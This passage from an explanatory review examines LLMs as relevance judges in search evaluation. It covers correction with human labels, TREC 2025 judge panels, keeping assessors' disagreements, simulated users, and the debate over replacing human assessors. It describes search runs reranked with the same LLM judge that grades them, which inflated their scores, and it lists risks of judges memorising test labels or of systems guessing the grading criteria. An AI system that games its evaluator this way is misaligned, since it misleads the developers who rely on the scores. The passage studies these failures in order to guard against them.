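In an A/B test, daily sales rose by 4.07% with T1 and 1.74% with T2. Divekar and Majumder credit their method with predicting this order, but the corrected estimates did so in only three of six combinations of cut-off and strictness. The human labels alone did so in all six, and the LLM alone in none. The differences are small enough for chance to explain much of this, but the results give no evidence that the correction was a better way to choose between T1 and T2 than using the 100 human-labelled queries alone.

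The A/B test also shows why an overall correction isn't enough for fairness. Across all reformulated queries, click-through rates rose by 5.71% with T1 and 4.26% with T2. For queries that mixed Hindi and English, they rose by 0.77% with T1 but fell by 1.54% with T2. The offline estimates pooled all users. With a separate estimate for mixed-language queries, Amazon might have found the problem with T2 before showing it to customers, though this would have required more labels from that group.

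On ESCI, a public collection of shopping queries, the reported gain from adding LLM labels was moderate. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error of precision fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points when Claude 3 Sonnet labelled 60,000 more, which is about the error expected from 48 human-labelled queries alone. Sonnet's labels cost $946, while people working at the speed of the experts in India could have labelled the extra 18 queries in about 20 minutes. Using only 3,000 LLM-labelled queries gave a standard error of 3.67, equivalent to 44 human-labelled queries, and would cost about $47.

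Even this gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with 60,000 queries, which is no improvement. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, repeats the more favourable figure. He also warns that the correction may fail if the labelled queries are older than the ones it is applied to, and that the calculation assumes that documents are relevant independently of one another. The independence assumption doesn't matter for precision, because expected precision is the average of the documents' probabilities of being relevant, whether or not those probabilities are independent. It would matter for a measure such as the chance of finding at least one useful result.

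### Panels of LLM judges

Another approach is to take a majority vote of several LLM judges, which can widen the gap between groups. Suppose each of five judges wrongly rejects 30% of A's relevant pages and 60% of B's, and their errors are independent. The vote will wrongly reject 16% of A's relevant pages and 68% of B's, so the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 52. If the judges' errors are correlated, voting will change these rates less in either direction.

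The largest recent test of a panel of LLM judges in search comes from a 2025 TREC contest, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The organisers replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences, such as one about athletes' pay, the business of sport, and how equipment and training affect its popularity. NIST assessors judged results for 22 of the 105 requests. A panel of five models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model) also graded the results.

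The panel ranked whole systems much as the assessors did, but agreed with them less closely on individual requests. In the published nDCG@30 scores, both put the same ten of the 46 runs at the top, with the same two in first and second place. Within those ten, tau is only 0.51. One run fell from fourth with human labels to eighth with the panel's, and another rose from ninth to fifth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the ten runs have fairly close human scores and there were only 22 requests. Even so, a developer choosing between good systems couldn't rely on the panel's order.

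Some of the agreement also came from the contest's design. Assessors graded each document by how many parts of the request it covered, and the panel used the same list of parts. GPT-4.1, one of the five judges, had written the final draft of that list, which people then edited. The assessors and the panel therefore shared a definition of relevance that came partly from an LLM. The panel also had to lower a document's grade by one or two if it contained unrelated material, a rule in its prompt that wasn't in the assessors' scale. This could penalise providers of long, general pages.

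A panel can favour systems built on its own members. Dietz and colleagues recommend leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system being graded. In the 2025 contest, a run by the organisers that used a ranker based on Qwen3 came seventh with both the human labels and the panel's, so that case shows no sign of favouritism. The results don't show how much the panel improved on its best single member, which a developer would need to know before paying for five models.

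### Keeping people's disagreements

A majority vote hides minority opinions among human assessors, as it does among LLMs. In the Brazilian legal collection, the auditors all gave the same grade to just over half of the pairs, and they all chose "partly relevant" in only 11 cases.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore also checked whether each LLM's grade fell within the range of the auditors' grades, which avoids penalising an LLM for agreeing with one auditor instead of another. However, the test is easiest to pass where the auditors disagree most. If their grades run from 0 to 2, every possible grade passes.

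Keeping the whole distribution of labels preserves more information. Oosterhuis and colleagues define relevance as the average grade that human raters would give, and estimate it from the LLM's probability for each grade. But those probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its own answer, which may not match the distribution of human grades. For example, an LLM could assign 95% probability to a grade that only 60% of people would give.

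Even an accurate distribution doesn't help minority users unless the measure takes them into account. Suppose 60% of people who search for "dog day afternoon meaning" want the film and 40% want the phrase. System X returns four pages about the film, and system Y returns two about each. With majority labels, X has a precision of 1 and Y has 0.5. If each page is instead scored by the share of people who want it, X averages 0.6 and Y still averages 0.5. X scores higher both times, although it gives 40% of searchers nothing useful.

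A better measure for this query is the share of searchers who find at least one useful page, which is 60% for X and 100% for Y. To calculate it, an evaluator must keep each assessor's labels together. If it stores only the percentage of people who accept each page and treats the pages as independent, it will estimate 97% for X and 94% for Y, and again choose the wrong system. Keeping labels together adds no cost, but several people have to judge every page, and three assessors per query cost about three times as much as one.

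### Checking simulated users

Correction can also work for simulated users if real people attempt the same tasks. In Seshadri and colleagues' retail study, correction would lower the simulated success rate for AAVE speakers and hardly change the rate for speakers of Standard American English. But simulated users respond to what the system does, so a correction measured on the current system may be wrong for its replacement. Comparing two systems for two groups, with 200 human sessions for each combination, would take 800 sessions. Each success rate would still have a margin of error of about 6 points if the differences between human and simulated results varied as much as in the earlier example.

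Correction can't recover requests that the simulated users never make. Developers first have to collect tasks from real requests or from people in the groups they want to serve.

The June 2026 tutorial paper by Ma and colleagues makes its comparison of a person and an agent part of a procedure for improving the simulation. Developers first write down the persona and a "contract" that sets the task's limits. They then record every input and action, the agent's stated reasons, and the model's settings. After checking this record for errors and demographic bias, they note which part of the simulation failed and revise the persona or the contract.

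In one exercise from a tutorial by Ma and colleagues, participants play an assigned persona, choose items from a fixed list, and compare their choices with the agent's. Ma and colleagues treat a single comparison as a diagnosis, not as statistical validation. The tutorial reports no measured gains in accuracy.

The exercise may fail to detect stereotypes, because a student who plays a retired farmer may rely on the same ones as the model. The student's and the model's choices could then match without resembling those of any real farmer. The agent's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. If developers keep revising a persona until it matches one person, they need to test it on other people afterwards.

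Dietz and colleagues describe a more limited use of simulation at Canva, a design software company. An LLM invents an item, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query someone might use to find the first item again. Statistics from real users determine what the items and queries are like. The correct result is known, so the test needs no relevance judge, and Canva's developers can inspect every search without reading anyone's private documents. They then test promising changes on real users. This catches mistakes with little effort, but a search for one known item can't show whether the system serves people with different ideas of relevance.

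### The dispute over replacing assessors

Supporters of replacing human assessors with LLMs cite the close agreement on system rankings and Thomas and colleagues' finding that LLMs label better than crowd workers. The switch could also save a lot of money. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a big TREC evaluation in the tens of thousands of dollars.

Agreement statistics can make an LLM judge look better than a person when it isn't. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an LLM's ratings of chatbot answers matched the average of three human ratings more closely than the human raters matched one another. The researchers suggest that averaging removed some of the individual raters' noise. For example, if any two raters correlate at 0.40, another rater of the same quality would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of three. A fair comparison would test the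 LLM and an additional person against the same average.

Opponents of LLM judges argue that only people can define relevance, because search results are supposed to be useful to people. This argument still allows the use of an LLM that predicts people's judgements well, but someone has to keep checking its predictions against people, and a high score from an LLM can't by itself show that users are better off. The predictions should ultimately be checked against the judgements of searchers themselves rather than hired assessors, because an LLM could predict what searchers want better than an assessor does.

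The practical objection is circularity, since a system can rank its results with the same LLM judge that evaluates it. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this with the top 60 runs from a 2024 TREC contest. UMBRELA's labels and human labels ranked the original runs similarly, with a tau of 0.84. They then used UMBRELA's labels to reorder the results in every run. This improved the runs according to human labels too, but the tau between the two rankings fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

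This is an extreme case, because the rankers had access to the exact labels used to grade them. Reordering also made the runs more alike, and their human scores were closer together afterwards, so tau would probably have fallen somewhat even with an independent judge. The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the drop in tau. A developer who saw 0.95 would conclude that almost no improvement was possible.

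One way to avoid this problem is to train a separate judge for each topic. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trained a classifier for each topic on one assessor's labels and used it to label the remaining documents. System rankings based on the classifiers' labels matched rankings based on human labels better than those based on prompted LLMs' labels did. A ranker can't easily copy such a judge without the assessor's labels. But the classifier learns that assessor's interpretation of the topic, including any bias, and someone has to label documents for every new topic.

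Dietz and colleagues list 14 ways LLM evaluation can go wrong, each with a test and a safeguard. The table shows six that are relevant to whether an LLM could replace assessors.

| Problem | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is also part of a search system | Compare system rankings from LLM and human labels | Don't grade a system with a judge it may contain |
| All the judges think alike | Collect independent labels from people of different backgrounds | Measure the loss of variety before relying on personas |
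| The judge was validated on old systems | Repeat the validation on recent ones | Collect new systems and labels regularly |
| The model changes | Repeat the validation with each version | Keep rechecking the judge |
| The model saw the test labels in training | Compare results on old and new topics | Keep some topics secret |
| An LLM can guess the hidden labels or grading criteria | Ask one to guess them | Use criteria that are hard to predict |

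These safeguards require a continuing supply of human labels, so an organisation that follows them can reduce its use of assessors but not end it. Dietz and colleagues, who include university and company researchers with differing views, accept LLM labels in research only if the researchers have recently checked the judge against real users' judgements, shown that it didn't influence the systems being graded, and measured its likely biases.

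TREC has begun to organise such checks. In a pilot that ran until the end of January 2026, LLM judges graded anonymised runs from four of the 2025 contests, according to the TREC Auto-Judge website. Farzi and colleagues explain that the judges grade the runs before the human labels are released, so the models can't have learned those labels in training. They plan to repeat the test with new topics and models, since any single result may soon be out of date.

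The benchmark compares how each LLM judge and people rank systems, label individual items, and choose the better of two answers. It gives extra weight to identifying the best systems, where earlier LLM judges did worst. None of these comparisons separates errors by user or provider group, but researchers could add a measure that does.
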